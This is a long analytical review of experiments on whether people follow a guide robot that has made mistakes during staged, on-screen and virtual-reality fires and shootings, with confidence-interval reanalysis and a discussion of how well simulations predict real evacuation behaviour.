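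Participants in screen-based simulations are not in physical danger. Several people in the survival maze wrote that they felt real pressure to get out, while others compared it to going for a high score in a video game. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that pretending to be in an emergency at home is unlikely to produce the same adrenaline or emotional state as a real one. They also could not control participants' surroundings, so someone watching television might miss an important part of the experiment.

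The robot was not physically present either, which may matter more for obedience than for understanding. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and co-workers in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it did so over video.

The simulations also left out the delay before people start to leave, which took up most of the evacuation time in the Portsmouth lectures. In the virtual office, the alarm, the order to leave and the time limit came at almost the same time, so the experiment measured which way people went, not whether a robot could get them to leave.

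In their 2015 paper, Robinette and colleagues summarized their earlier work by saying that after a robot makes a single mistake, most people will not follow it in a later emergency. The Georgia Tech Research Institute later said, in similarly absolute terms, that people in the simulations did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Both descriptions fit the virtual office better than the survival maze, where half the participants used a bad robot again. Still, both experiments gave the researchers good reason to expect that many people would stop following a robot that got lost in a real building.

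To explain why that did not happen in the staged fire, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) suggested in *The Development of Overtrust* that people may trust a faulty robot more when they feel in actual danger. The maze results don't support this idea. When the stakes changed from a dollar to imaginary survival, fewer people chose the robot initially, and fewer went back to it after it had failed. But nobody in either maze was in danger, so the mazes are a weak test of what real fear would do.

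## The staged fire at Georgia Tech

Robinette and four co-workers repeated the virtual office experiment in a building at Georgia Tech, with a physical robot, artificial smoke and a working alarm, to see whether people would also reject a faulty guide in a real corridor. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main study followed the robot, although it had led half of them badly only minutes earlier. Robinette said the researchers had expected too little trust and thought "we'd have to do something to prove the robot was trustworthy" (quoted in Ubergizmo, 2016).

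### The tour

Most of the 42 volunteers were college students. According to Wagner's slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, 26 of them took part in the main study, 13 for each kind of tour, and the payment was $10. The other 16 took part in smaller follow-up experiments with more obvious failures.

The volunteers heard a partly true cover story that didn't mention a fire. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers told them that they would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and answer questions about it, and that the study was also testing how well the robot could guide people to a room. This explained the robot's presence and gave people a reason to notice how well it performed. It also made following the robot part of the task they had agreed to, and the researchers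 later acknowledged that some people may have thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment.

The robot was brightly coloured and had an "Emergency Guide Robot" sign on its side, which stayed unlit during the tour. A hidden researcher steered it, a setup roboticists call a "Wizard of Oz" design, so the team could stage the same mistake repeatedly without relying on navigation software. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a guide robot, not whether a robot could guide them.

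The robot led 13 people directly to the conference room. It led the other 13 into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before going to the right one, according to Georgia Tech's press release *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* This error was much like the detour in the virtual office.

### The smoke

The participant completed a survey about robots and read the article in the conference room with the door closed, while the researchers filled the hallway with non-toxic artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. A participant who opened the door saw the smoke, and saw the robot before reaching the exit they knew. Red LEDs now lit the robot's sign, and its white arms pointed toward an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the participant had come in through was still open and marked with exit signs.

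The marked exit and the main entrance were separate doors in the virtual office but the same door here, so participants had both a sign and a remembered route leading away from the robot. This should have made the robot easier to reject than it was on screen. But it was also harder to reject in one way, because the researchers were hiding the coming emergency and could not remind participants beforehand, as they had on screen, that any route was allowed.

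The back exit was a real exit, and nobody in the main study would have come to harm by using it. The robot's directions during the fire were unfamiliar and conflicted with the signs, but they were not wrong, so following them doesn't show whether participants overtrusted the robot.

### Who the 26 were

Ubergizmo reports that 30 people took part in the main study. The researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and another two stayed in the conference room. The finding that all 26 followed the robot therefore covers only people who came out into the hallway and met it.

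The two people who stayed behind never chose between the exits, so it makes sense to leave them out when measuring which way people go. They should be counted when measuring how many people a guide robot would get out of a building, because a robot outside a closed door cannot help someone who stays inside reading. With them included, the figure is 26 out of 28, or 93%.

### What participants said

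Most participants whose robot made a mistake on the tour said afterwards that they had noticed it. Overlooking the error therefore doesn't fully explain the result, although a few participants may have missed it.

When asked why they followed the robot, most participants said they felt that it knew more than they did, or that nobody would or could program it to lead people astray. Wagner and colleagues report that several others treated the danger as part of the experiment, and some said they had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Few had noticed the exit sign, because they were concentrating on the robot. On the questionnaire, participants rated the emergency low on realism, although Wagner's slides show a marked change on a confusion scale.

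These answers imply different things about overtrust. Someone who thinks nobody could program a robot to mislead people still considers it highly reliable despite the tour, whereas someone who thinks the smoke is part of an experiment has judged the danger correctly and loses little by taking a longer route. The low realism scores suggest that the second kind of participant was fairly common.

The researchers can't tell from the survey which of these beliefs made people follow, because everyone in the main study followed the robot, leaving no refusals to compare. For the same reason, they can't conclude that realism made no difference, even though participants followed whether or not they found the emergency realistic.

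### A broken robot, an immobile robot and a dark room

Once everyone had followed, the researchers looked for a failure bad enough to stop people. They tried three, with five or six people each:

- **Broken robot (5 people).** The robot stopped moving during the tour. An experimenter apologised, said that it was "broken again" and told the participant how to get to the conference room.
- **Immobilised robot (5 people).** The robot stayed immobile.
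- **Incorrect guidance (6 people).** During the fire, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and with furniture blocking the way in.

Wagner and colleagues report that, across the main study and three variants, 27 of the 29 people whose robot had failed in some way followed it or stood by it. Thirteen of those 27 had taken the faulty tour in the main study. That leaves 14 of the 16 people in the variants; the other two did neither.

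The two who left were probably both in the dark-room group. The Christian Science Monitor quotes the researchers as writing that "the only method we found" to convince people not to follow the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself. If both were in that group, all five people in the broken-robot group followed a robot that a staff member had just told them was out of order. Two departures out of six would also fit the published statement that, even with the dark room, the majority did not leave safely by the way they had come in. The other four would then have headed for the dark room or stayed with the robot. The press release confirms that at least some headed for the room.

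Robinette says in that release that "all of the volunteers followed the robot's instructions". That is true of the main study but not of all 42 people. "Followed or stood by" also combines two different responses. Someone who walks toward a dark, blocked room is clearly following the robot, but someone who stands next to it in a smoky hallway may be waiting for better instructions, or may have stopped believing it without knowing what else to do. Both are still in the building, which is what would matter in a fire.

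How much weight can the remark about errors during the emergency bear? If two of the 42 people were always going to leave by the front, whatever the robot did, the chance that both would happen to be in the group of six is

(6 × 5) / (42 × 41) ≈ 1.7%.

So the dark room probably did put people off, if both departures occurred there. It is less clear that they had lost trust in the robot itself. A person might refuse to climb over furniture into an unlit room whoever was pointing at it, much as most of the crowd at Summerland ignored staff directions to a private staircase. The broken robot is a better test of whether people hold a past failure against a guide, because the route it offered during the fire was not obviously bad, and nobody in that test seems to have done so.

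### What thirteen out of thirteen can show

A result of 100% looks more precise than it is. Let *f* be the true share of people, among those like the volunteers, who would follow the robot after a faulty tour. If they choose independently, the chance that 13 in a row all follow is *f* multiplied by itself 13 times, or *f*¹³. The usual exact 95% interval includes every value of *f* for which that chance is at least 2.5%. Its lower end is therefore

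*f* = 0.025^(1/13) ≈ 0.75.

None of the 13 people refused to follow the robot, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of following anywhere from three-quarters to 100%. If one person in ten would have refused, the researchers would still have had about a one in four chance of seeing no refusals.

The same calculation gives the following intervals for the other groups. The counts for the broken robot and the dark room are the probable ones worked out above.

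| Group | Followed or stood by the robot | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tour | 13 of 13 | 75% to 100% |
| Faulty tour | 13 of 13 | 75% to 100% |
| Three variants combined | 14 of 16 | 62% to 98% |
| Broken robot | 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| Dark room | 4 of 6 | 22% to 96% |

Even the low end of the faulty-tour interval is far above the rate in the virtual office. If people had followed the robot at the virtual office's rate of 24%, the chance of all 13 following it would be about one in a hundred million. The staged fire had few participants, but enough to show that the virtual result did not carry over to that hallway.

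The experiment was not large enough to show that the faulty tour had no effect. If everyone followed a robot that had performed well and 85% followed one that had got lost, that would be a real loss of trust, but it could easily go undetected with 13 people in each group. The researchers would have needed roughly 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 100% to 90%. The measure also has a ceiling, because a participant might leave the conference room with much less confidence in the robot but still just enough to go where it pointed. The experiment would then record the same result as if the tour had made no difference.

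Two details could widen the interval further. If three of the 13 did not realise that the tour had gone wrong, only ten people followed a robot they knew had failed, and the lower end falls to 69%. If the two people who stayed in the conference room had both taken the faulty tour and are counted as not following, the result becomes 13 out of 15, with an interval from 60% to 98%. Neither change brings the result near the rate on screen.

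These intervals account only for chance, not for possible bias from the sample or the setting. Most participants were college students at one technical university, who may be more inclined than other people to assume that a robot works. The researchers listed this among their reservations. Participants may also have been polite to the robot because they were taking part in an experiment.

### The missing comparison groups

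None of the five groups had to find the way out without a robot, and none had a human guide. The lack of these comparison groups limits the experiment more than the number of participants does.

The real fires suggest that most visitors would have gone back the way they came without a robot. But the researchers had put smoke in the hallway back to the entrance, so some participants might have chosen the back of the building even without a robot. It is very unlikely that all 26 would have, so the robot almost certainly changed some people's route, but it is impossible to say whether it did so for nearly everyone or for only half.

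Including a human guide would have tested whether people respond differently to a robot than to a person, since every student at Portsmouth had followed the lecturer who named an exit. The most useful comparison would have been a member of staff who wandered into the wrong room, walked in circles, and then stood in the smoke pointing to the back exit. Whether participants followed that person as readily as the robot would have shown whether the result applied to guides in general or only to robots.

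### Later evacuations behind a working robot

Wagner's group at Pennsylvania State University later ran a larger series of physical evacuations, described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023). A robot led participants, alone or in groups, to a cubicle to read an article, and a smoke alarm then went off without warning. They could follow the robot to an unfamiliar exit or leave the way they had come in. A single robot shepherded some participants, while three robots at fixed points passed the others along to the exit.

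The researchers mainly wanted to describe how people move, not to test a hypothesis about trust. They recorded how long people took to respond to the alarm, how fast they walked, how far they stayed from the robot and how long they took to get out.

*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports that 112 people were tested across the various conditions and that 95.28% followed the robot's guidance. That percentage matches 101 out of 106 people but no whole number out of 112, so the calculation presumably leaves out six people. The 95% confidence interval for 101 out of 106 is about 89% to 98%, which is somewhat too narrow because people evacuating in a group don't choose independently.

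People got out faster with several robots than with one, but the time they waited before leaving did not differ. This is weak evidence against the idea that a robot helps mainly by getting people to leave sooner, because the researchers compared robot systems with one another and not with an alarm alone.

Nayyar and colleagues used a different procedure from the Georgia Tech study for the 14 people who each had a shepherding robot to themselves. These participants were 20 to 65 years old and received $50. The robot, again remotely controlled, stayed in the room while the participant read. Four minutes after the participant sat down, an experimenter set off the alarm, and the robot turned to the door and gestured toward it. It could therefore prompt someone inclined to stay seated, which the Georgia Tech robot could not do from the hallway. There were alarms but no artificial smoke, and both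 exits had clear signs.

Twelve of the 14 participants followed the robot, so high rates of following do not depend on smoke or on one building in Atlanta. But this robot had led people to the room without getting lost, which makes the test closer to a repeat of the direct tour than of the faulty one. The result therefore doesn't show how readily people would follow a robot after it made a mistake.

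Nayyar and colleagues used the recordings to model how an evacuee walks behind a robot. Cameras in the rooms and corridors filmed each person at 40 frames a second. Software located the person's left ankle in each frame and converted it to a position on the floor, and did much the same for the robot. A machine-learning algorithm then learned to predict the person's position from the positions of the person and the robot a quarter of a second earlier. The researchers trained it on 11 of the 12 people who had followed the robot and tested it on the twelfth, repeating this until they had tested it on all 12.

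The average error was 9.9 centimetres. Nayyar and colleagues call it a "shocking result" that the model works so well on people it has not seen, since one might expect evacuees to move unpredictably. It is less shocking because the model predicts only a quarter of a second ahead. At an ordinary walking pace of about 1.3 metres a second, a person covers some 33 centimetres in that time, so the error is nearly a third of the distance walked. Nayyar and colleagues do not compare the model with a simple rule, such as assuming that people keep going in the same direction at the same speed, which might do about as well.

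The model was much less accurate on five people's tracks from an earlier screen-based simulation, with an average error of 6.7 metres. That simulation used a larger building and recorded positions only once a second. The researchers consider the error reasonable given the differences in scale and speed, but it could put an evacuee in the wrong corridor.

Nayyar and Wagner hope that such models will eventually let them simulate realistic evacuee movement in virtual buildings, or estimate how long a particular school would take to empty. In the simulations they had been using, the crowd ran to an exit at a fixed speed. They also planned to study what people do when the robot changes its directions partway, has to get through a closed door, or tells them to shelter where they are, and when actors ignore it. The current model covers only people who have already decided to follow the robot. Because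 the researchers left out the two people who did not follow it, the model can predict a follower's next step but not whether someone will follow.

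## Immersive virtual reality experiments with fires and shootings

The staged fire at Georgia Tech had no comparison group without a robot, and its robot pointed to a safe exit. Alan Wagner, who worked on it, later joined Colin Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced, to build a virtual reality experiment that avoids both problems. Participants wore headsets, and the robot led the way toward a fire or a shooter. The team published its results in *Computers in Human Behavior*. The Korean journalist 홍 (2026), in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, reports that 59% of participants went with the robot, although it had twice lost its way and said so. When the robot switched itself off instead, everyone fled or hid.

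This time the researchers expected participants to tend to follow even an unreliable robot, as Wagner and colleagues wrote in 2022. According to *How I AI*, UC Merced's profile of Holbrook's laboratory, he came to the subject from evolutionary anthropology and social psychology after plans for autonomous drone swarms alarmed him at briefings funded by the US Air Force. He thinks almost all research in the field aims to make people trust robots more, when they may already trust them too much.

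### From the real laboratory to a virtual campus

Wagner and colleagues turned to virtual reality because convincing emergencies are hard to stage. Researchers learn little from people who don't believe in the fire, and people who do believe in it may panic and hurt themselves. A headset can also record where people look and how much their pupils dilate.

The experiment starts in an ordinary room with a physical robot. In the version that Holbrook and colleagues described in 2023, the robot explains that the study will use robot guides to collect feedback on possible new campus buildings. The participant sits in a swivel chair and wears shoe attachments that convert sliding steps into walking or running. Through the headset, the participant sees a copy of the same room, with the same furniture and the robot in the same place. The copy includes a red stapler on a desk, according to 홍. After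 about a minute of walking practice, the robot directs the participant to a lift to the other buildings. The lift is invented, but it is in a part of the laboratory the participant has never seen, so they have no way of knowing that.

In the first building, the robot gives a short tour and then invites the participant to explore for two minutes while it follows. It reminds them that they can use any exit and has them lead the way out, so that they don't later assume they must follow it. About five minutes pass without incident.

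Participants might also assume that the robot knows where the danger is, since the same researchers programmed the robot and the virtual emergency. To discourage this assumption, the robot tells them that its software is separate from the program that randomly selects buildings and events. When asking for consent, the research assistants warn participants that the events could include life-threatening emergencies. Participants in the staged fire received no such warning, so the virtual fire was probably less surprising.

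In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors, reports that it is lost and eventually finds the room where the participant fills in a questionnaire. The emergency begins a few seconds after the participant finishes.

These precautions don't fully separate the robot from the experimenter. By the time of the emergency, the robot had explained the study, taught participants how to walk in virtual reality and told them when to answer questions. Participants had agreed to do what it said, and two minutes of free exploration may not have changed that habit. They could also have concluded that the robot was bad at finding rooms but reliable at running the experiment.

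### The fire and the shooting

In the shooting, the participant hears shots and screams and sees other characters run. The participant sees the shooter kill one of them, and a nearby window shatters. A large whiteboard in the room provides a place to hide, but the robot asks the participant to follow it to another room and hide there. After a minute, it asks them to look out of the door. It then leads them along the corridor, makes another navigation error and heads for a distant exit near the shooter, away from closer exits that other characters have used to escape.

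In the simulated fire, smoke quickly fills the building and other characters collapse, while the robot leads the participant past clearly marked exits. For the published study, according to 홍, the researchers added a device worn around the neck that gave off the smell of smoke, and a heater that supplied warm air. They made their own recordings of screams and breaking glass for the shooting.

Holbrook and colleagues had also been working on a full-body suit with 90 channels of electrical stimulation, so that a simulated injury would cause real pain. This would address a weakness of virtual emergencies, where a wrong turn has no consequences for the participant. Heat and smell make a fire more vivid but give people little reason to avoid it.

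The two scenarios test a robot's influence differently. Hiding from a shooter can be sensible, so the robot's first instruction in that scenario is not obviously bad. The other characters also show participants which exits work. In the fire, the collapsing characters show how dangerous the smoke is, but not how to get out. People might therefore follow the robot more readily in one scenario than in the other. The 59% that 홍 reports covers both scenarios, so it is not an estimate of how many people would follow a robot into a fire. If equal numbers of people faced each emergency, the rate could be 59% in both, or 75% in one and 43% in the other.

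UC Merced also reports that in one of the laboratory's studies, over half of the participants delayed leaving because the robot told them to stay. A robot meant to shorten pre-evacuation time could therefore lengthen it. But people in real fires often delay without being told to, so the robot's effect is the difference between this share and the share who delay when nobody tells them to stay.

### How precise the results are

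About 300 university students took part. Of those with a humanoid robot, 69% followed it past safe exits or hiding places toward the danger, compared with 49% of those with a less humanlike robot.

The overall figure of 59% is halfway between the two, which suggests that the groups were about the same size. Allowing for rounding, each must have contained between 45% and 55% of the people with a working robot. The 2023 design had a third group, whose robot switched itself off. If the researchers divided 300 students equally among the three groups, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly as follows.

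| Group, assuming 100 people in each | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 69% followed | 59% to 78% |
| Less humanlike robot | 49% followed | 39% to 59% |
| Both working robots together | 59% followed | 52% to 66% |
| Robot switched off | 100% fled or hid | 96% to 100% |

On the same assumption, the interval for the difference between the two robots runs from about 7 to 33 percentage points, or from about 1 to 39 if each group had only 50 people. The humanoid's advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be slight or very large.

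### When the robot switched itself off

In the control condition, the robot announced, "There is an emergency, I will power down", and then did nothing. This group provides the comparison that was missing at Georgia Tech. If participants had been indifferent to the danger, or unable to find an exit or a hiding place, some people in this group should also have moved toward the fire or the shooter, but none did. The robots that stayed on must therefore have caused nearly all of the movement toward danger.

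The control group does not show that participants were afraid, because people also run from gunfire in video games as part of playing. They might also follow a guide in a game to see what happens next. Curiosity was the most common reason people gave for returning to a bad robot in the screen-based mazes. The heat and screams were meant to make participants less likely to treat the experiment as a game, and measuring grip strength or pupil size could show whether they worked.

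The control robot's message that it was powering down may also have affected people's behavior, since it implied that they should look after themselves. A silent robot, or no robot, would have been a better control. The change would probably have made little difference, because few people need a prompt to flee gunfire.

A larger gap is that the 2023 design included no guidance other than a robot's. If 59% of people would also follow a human guide who had got lost twice, or an arrow on the wall, the finding would be about obedience to directions in an emergency, whatever their source. The lecturer at Portsmouth and the wardens in Lu and colleagues' virtual station both influenced which exit people chose, so a human guide might attract at least as many followers as the humanoid. An arrow might attract fewer, since the less humanlike robot did, but this guess is based on only two robots.

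All three groups in the design also saw the robot get lost, so the experiment can't measure how many more people would have followed a robot that made no mistakes. If 90% would have, the errors put off about a third of them. If 60% would have, the errors made almost no difference. The study is good evidence that many people follow a robot despite its mistakes, but it provides no evidence that they ignore the mistakes.

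Even so, these results are stronger evidence of overtrust than those from the staged fire, because these robots led people toward visible danger. With a safe exit close by, following the robot could hardly be a better way out unless it had detected some danger beyond the exit. After its two wrong turns, participants had little reason to believe it had. Those who believed so anyway were probably overtrusting it, but anyone who followed out of habit or curiosity may not have trusted it at all.

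### Why a humanlike robot might attract more followers

The humanoid in the design papers is RoboThespian, a commercial robot. The less humanlike one is Emergie, a pair of arms attached to a TurtleBot, the small wheeled robot used in the earlier tests of guidance signals. According to UC Merced, the laboratory has since also used Ameca, another humanoid, and dog-shaped and tank-like robots.

Earlier evacuation experiments had shown little about how a robot's appearance affects trust. The two robots in the virtual mall received almost the same ratings, but neither looked much like a person, and the staged fire used only one robot. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024), a study of threat identification, found that participants trusted the most humanlike of several virtual robots modestly more than the least humanlike.

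According to the same paper, psychologists expect people to attribute human traits to machines more readily when they don't understand how the machine works, when they need to make sense of it in order to deal with it, or when they want company. All three conditions could apply to someone in a burning building with a robot whose software they can't inspect, so people may be most inclined to treat a robot as a person during an emergency.

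Some of the 20-point difference between RoboThespian and Emergie could come from their size or how clearly they gestured, rather than from how human they look. A robot as low as a TurtleBot is easy to lose sight of in smoke or behind a running crowd. To isolate the effect of a human appearance, the researchers would need to compare robots of the same height and speed that gave the same signals and differed only in features such as a face.

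Another recent experiment appears to contradict the finding. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* describes a study that tracked people's trust in a robot through brain activity, hormones, behaviour and self-reports. A photograph from the study shows a participant talking with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Participants trusted the more engaging robot more, so they had more trust to lose in it. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that errors make people more suspicious of humanoid robots, especially expressive ones.

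Both results could be true, because a robot that people trust more at the start can lose more trust and still end up more trusted. Suppose 95% of people would follow a humanoid that had made no errors and 60% would follow a plainer robot. If errors cut those shares to 69% and 49%, the outcome would match the virtual reality results, even though the humanoid had lost more than twice as many followers. Without groups whose robots made no errors, we can't tell whether this happened. Conversation also differs from an evacuation because it gives people time to become suspicious, and they lose nothing by showing it.

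### What predicted following

홍 reports that participants who liked the robot were more likely to follow it into danger. If they rated it after the emergency began, the liking might be a result of following, because people who followed could have talked themselves into approving of the robot. A rating from before the emergency would rule this out. Under the study's design, participants rate how likable, intelligent and alive the robot seems, on a scale from 1 to 7, in the first building and again just after the robot gets lost. They answer further questions after escaping. 홍 describes the liking as something people already had, which suggests that the finding uses an earlier rating.

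Even an early rating would not prove that liking the robot makes people follow it. Agreeable people may both give high ratings and tend to do as they are told. If participants liked the humanoid better, liking and appearance might also be two measures of the same effect. The researchers could check this by testing whether liking predicts following among people who had the same robot.

The number of possible predictors is a further reason for caution. The headset records where people look, how much they turn their heads and how close they stay to the robot, in addition to the questionnaire answers. If researchers test 20 unrelated measures at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one will seem to predict following is

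1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Holbrook and colleagues recognised this problem in 2023. They called their analysis exploratory and said they would preregister any apparent predictor, publicly committing to a prediction before trying to replicate the finding. Liking is a more plausible predictor than most, but researchers should test it the same way.

As 홍 summarises it, the researchers' explanation is that extreme stress narrows people's attention and strengthens their urge to rely on others, which is dangerous when they mistake a fallible machine for a well-meaning companion. This resembles Sime's affiliative model. By the time the shooting starts, the participant has spent longer with the robot than with anyone else in the virtual building. The results are compatible with this explanation but don't test it, because every participant faced an emergency, leaving no calm group for comparison.

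### Between the screen and the staged fire

The virtual reality results fall between those of the earlier experiments in which a robot made navigation errors on a tour before the alarm.

| Experiment | Followed after a faulty tour | Followed after a good tour | Where the robot directed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual office on a screen | 24% | 71% | An unmarked exit |
| Immersive VR, less humanlike robot | 49% | No such group in the design | Toward fire or gunfire |
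| Immersive VR, humanoid robot | 69% | No such group in the design | Toward fire or gunfire |
| Staged fire | 100% | 100% | An unfamiliar but usable exit |

The robots' destinations are a better explanation than their appearance for why the staged fire produced the highest rate. Following the Georgia Tech robot meant walking to the back of a smoky building, whereas following the virtual robots meant passing safe exits on the way to a fire or a shooter, so one would expect more people to refuse to follow the virtual robots. The Georgia Tech robot was a mobile base with arms and signs, which made it more like Emergie than RoboThespian. Yet if the true rate of following it had been 49%, the chance that all 13 people with a faulty tour would follow is about one in ten thousand.

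The difference between the online and virtual reality results is harder to explain, because more people followed the virtual reality robots even though their directions were plainly worse. In the online virtual office, asking about the robot's performance and reminding people that they could take any route may have discouraged them from following it, but the virtual reality experiment had versions of both. It asked how likable and intelligent the robot seemed, not whether it had done a good job, but that seems a small change for such a large effect. A more likely reason is that the virtual reality participants had met the robot in person and walked around with it for several minutes, while the online participants had only watched a robot on a monitor.

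Nearly everyone can also follow a robot in virtual reality. *Robot guided emergency evacuation from a simulated space station* reports that all nine participants followed an Astrobee, a small free-flying robot, to an escape module in a virtual International Space Station. With so few people, the true rate could be as low as 66%. None was an expert on the station, so they probably knew of no better route, and the robot was leading them to the right place. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports that when researchers repeated a physical evacuation in virtual reality, people's choices of exit closely matched those in the real building. So the headset itself probably isn't why the rate was only 59%.

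## How well staged and virtual emergencies predict real behaviour

A simulated emergency can resemble a real one in three ways. Participants may believe they are in danger, they may make the same choices people would in a physical building, and those choices may match what people do in an actual fire. Researchers call all three "ecological validity", the extent to which results hold outside the experiment, but a simulation can have one without the others. Most validation studies test the second by running the same evacuation in a building and in virtual reality.

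These studies can help explain why 24% of people followed a faulty robot in an on-screen simulation, 59% in a virtual reality headset and everyone in a smoky corridor. If screens or headsets distort people's choices that much, they should also do so in evacuations without a robot.

### One hotel, evacuated three times

In *A Study on Evacuation Behavior in Physical and Virtual Reality Experiments*, Arias, Mossberg and colleagues (2021) made the most detailed comparison, using three experiments set in a 35-storey Stockholm building where people can use the lifts during a fire. In the first, 67 people visited the real hotel, supposedly for a study of interior design. In the second, 72 people stood in a CAVE, a small room with screens for walls and floor, and in the third, 62 people wore headsets. Each person went alone to a room on the 16th floor. While they looked around it, a recorded voice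 announced a fire, told them to evacuate and said they could use the lifts.

Some people in the hotel and the CAVE saw extra flashing lights, which the headset version lacked, so the comparison leaves them out.

| Measure | Real hotel | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to leave the room | 35 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Tried the lifts first | 95% | 89% |
| Noticed two escape routes (room near the lifts) | 18% | 52% |
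| Looked at the sign on the lift lobby door (room near the stairs) | 50% | 84% |

The hotel average excludes one person who stayed in the room for 12 minutes, until a researcher told them to leave. Including that person raises the average to 52 seconds.

The two groups' exit choices were similar, but the samples were small. Two of about 45 people took the stairs in the hotel, compared with seven of 62 in headsets. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 percentage points fewer people taking the stairs in headsets to 18 points more, so headsets could still shift choices somewhat. The results would probably have shown a shift as large as the 41-point gap between the staged fire and the virtual reality robot study.

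The CAVE gave a very different result, with 40% of people taking the stairs. Arias and colleagues suspect that the controls caused the difference. People in headsets turned their bodies, but people in the CAVE had to turn with a hand controller and may have kept going the way they first set off because turning was awkward. If so, the controls used to move through a virtual building can affect people's route as much as the emergency does. The screen-based robot studies, in which people steered with arrow keys, could have had a similar problem.

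The close match in timing is partly a coincidence, because different delays of about the same length slowed each group. Some people in headsets apparently waited for the English version of the announcement, which came after the Swedish one. In the hotel, everyone spoke Swedish, but some people had to put on their shoes and couldn't tell whether the alarm was part of the study.

Few participants in headsets were frightened, and only 21 of the 62 said without qualification that they had forgotten they were in a laboratory. Their choices still matched those in the hotel, so a virtual fire can predict where people would go in a staged one even if they don't believe it is real.

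Of the 62 participants, 33 said that in a real emergency they would have gone straight to the stairs, yet nearly everyone in the hotel tried the lifts. People in both groups said the voice had told them to use the lifts, although it had only said that they could. They underestimated how readily they would defer to an official-sounding guide, and might make the same mistake if asked whether they would follow a robot that had just got lost.

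### Exit choices match better than movements

Other comparisons of virtual and real experiments have mostly found similar exit choices. Kobes, Helsloot and colleagues (2010), in *Exit choice, (pre-)movement time and (pre-)evacuation behaviour in hotel fire evacuation*, set out to validate a virtual research tool against real-life hotel experiments. According to Shipman, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms*, people in Kobes's non-immersive simulation chose the same exits as people in the hotel in some smoke scenarios but not in others. Results have been better with newer equipment. Feng, Duives and Hoogendoorn (2021), in *Using virtual reality to study pedestrian exit choice behaviour during evacuations*, found similar choices in a field experiment and in 360-degree video viewed through a headset. Shipman and colleagues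 also cite Kinateder and Warren, whose real and virtual experiments gave similar results on how other people affect the decision to start leaving.

*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports the comparison most relevant to guide robots. People made similar exit choices in the virtual reality headset and in the real building, and their evacuation times and trust in the robot also corresponded closely. This supports using headsets to study robot guidance, although a faulty tour by the robot might still affect people differently in the two settings.

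The way people move is harder to reproduce than the routes they choose. *Differentiating XR technologies to study pedestrian behaviour during fire evacuations* (Azad, Hoogendoorn and Feng, 2026) compared a physical evacuation with virtual reality, augmented reality and mixed reality, which combines real and virtual surroundings. Tactical behaviour, which includes choosing a route, was consistent across the virtual methods, but operational behaviour, the details of walking and avoiding obstacles, differed significantly. Mixed reality was the most effective at making people respond as if to a fire. Robot studies that use these methods are therefore more reliable on which exit people choose than on how closely they walk behind the robot.

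Even when average behaviour is the same in staged and virtual emergencies, different people may account for it. Shipman and colleagues staged a mock knife attack in a sports hall with 80 people, then recreated it in a virtual reality headset for 55 others. An aggressive actor burst in and announced that anyone he touched would leave with £5 instead of £40. In the virtual version, the other characters retraced movements recorded in the hall, but the researchers told participants that real people were controlling these characters.

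The hall and headset groups reported equivalent anxiety. The researchers then modelled what made people run instead of standing still. A woman's odds of starting to move at a given moment were less than half a man's in the hall but more than twice a man's in the headset, and the researchers have no explanation for the reversal. Seeing others run also had a stronger effect in the headset.

Shipman and colleagues conclude that virtual reality can produce data about as valid as data from physical experiments. Their results on speed and acceleration only moderately support this, since the virtual and physical results were statistically indistinguishable in 27 of 56 comparisons. They attribute some of the differences to noisier position measurements in the hall. The physical version was itself a game of tag for money, so even a perfect match would not show how people respond to a real knife.

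### What a headset adds to a screen

Interpreting the robot studies also requires a comparison between screens and headsets. *Comparative analysis of fire evacuation decision-making in immersive vs. non-immersive virtual reality* (Zhang, Paes and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 people who experienced a virtual fire on a laptop with 86 people who had used headsets two years earlier. Each participant entered a meeting room through one of its three exits, which made that exit the most familiar, and then heard an alarm. The researchers varied which exits had smoke, how far away they were and how many people were using them.

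Exit choices differed significantly between laptop and headset in only one of eight scenarios, in which smoke came from the familiar exit and the other two exits were clear. But people seem to have chosen for different reasons on the two devices, so the similar choices may not mean that a laptop is an adequate substitute for a headset. On the laptop, only smoke and distance had a clear effect. In the headset, familiarity roughly quadrupled the odds of choosing an exit over an otherwise identical one, and ten people heading for an exit had nearly as large an effect.

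The comparison has weaknesses. An effect can be significant in one group and not the other even if it is about the same size in both, especially when one group is larger, as the headset group was. People in headsets also walked around a real room, while people on laptops pressed keys. But the pattern fits the results from the virtual office at Georgia Tech, where few of the people who rejected the robot went back to the entrance they knew.

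If people respond to a robot as they do to another person, seeing it on a screen may weaken its influence too. It would also weaken the attraction of the familiar exit, so people could be either more or less likely to follow the robot on a screen than in person.

### What researchers cannot stage

None of these comparisons includes a real fire. Arias (2021), in *Application of Virtual Reality in the study of Human Behavior in Fire*, explains that heat can burn people and smoke can poison them, so experimenters use substitutes such as theatrical fog, sometimes with a mild irritant. These reproduce poor visibility and sore eyes, but it is unclear whether they make people behave as they would in a real fire.

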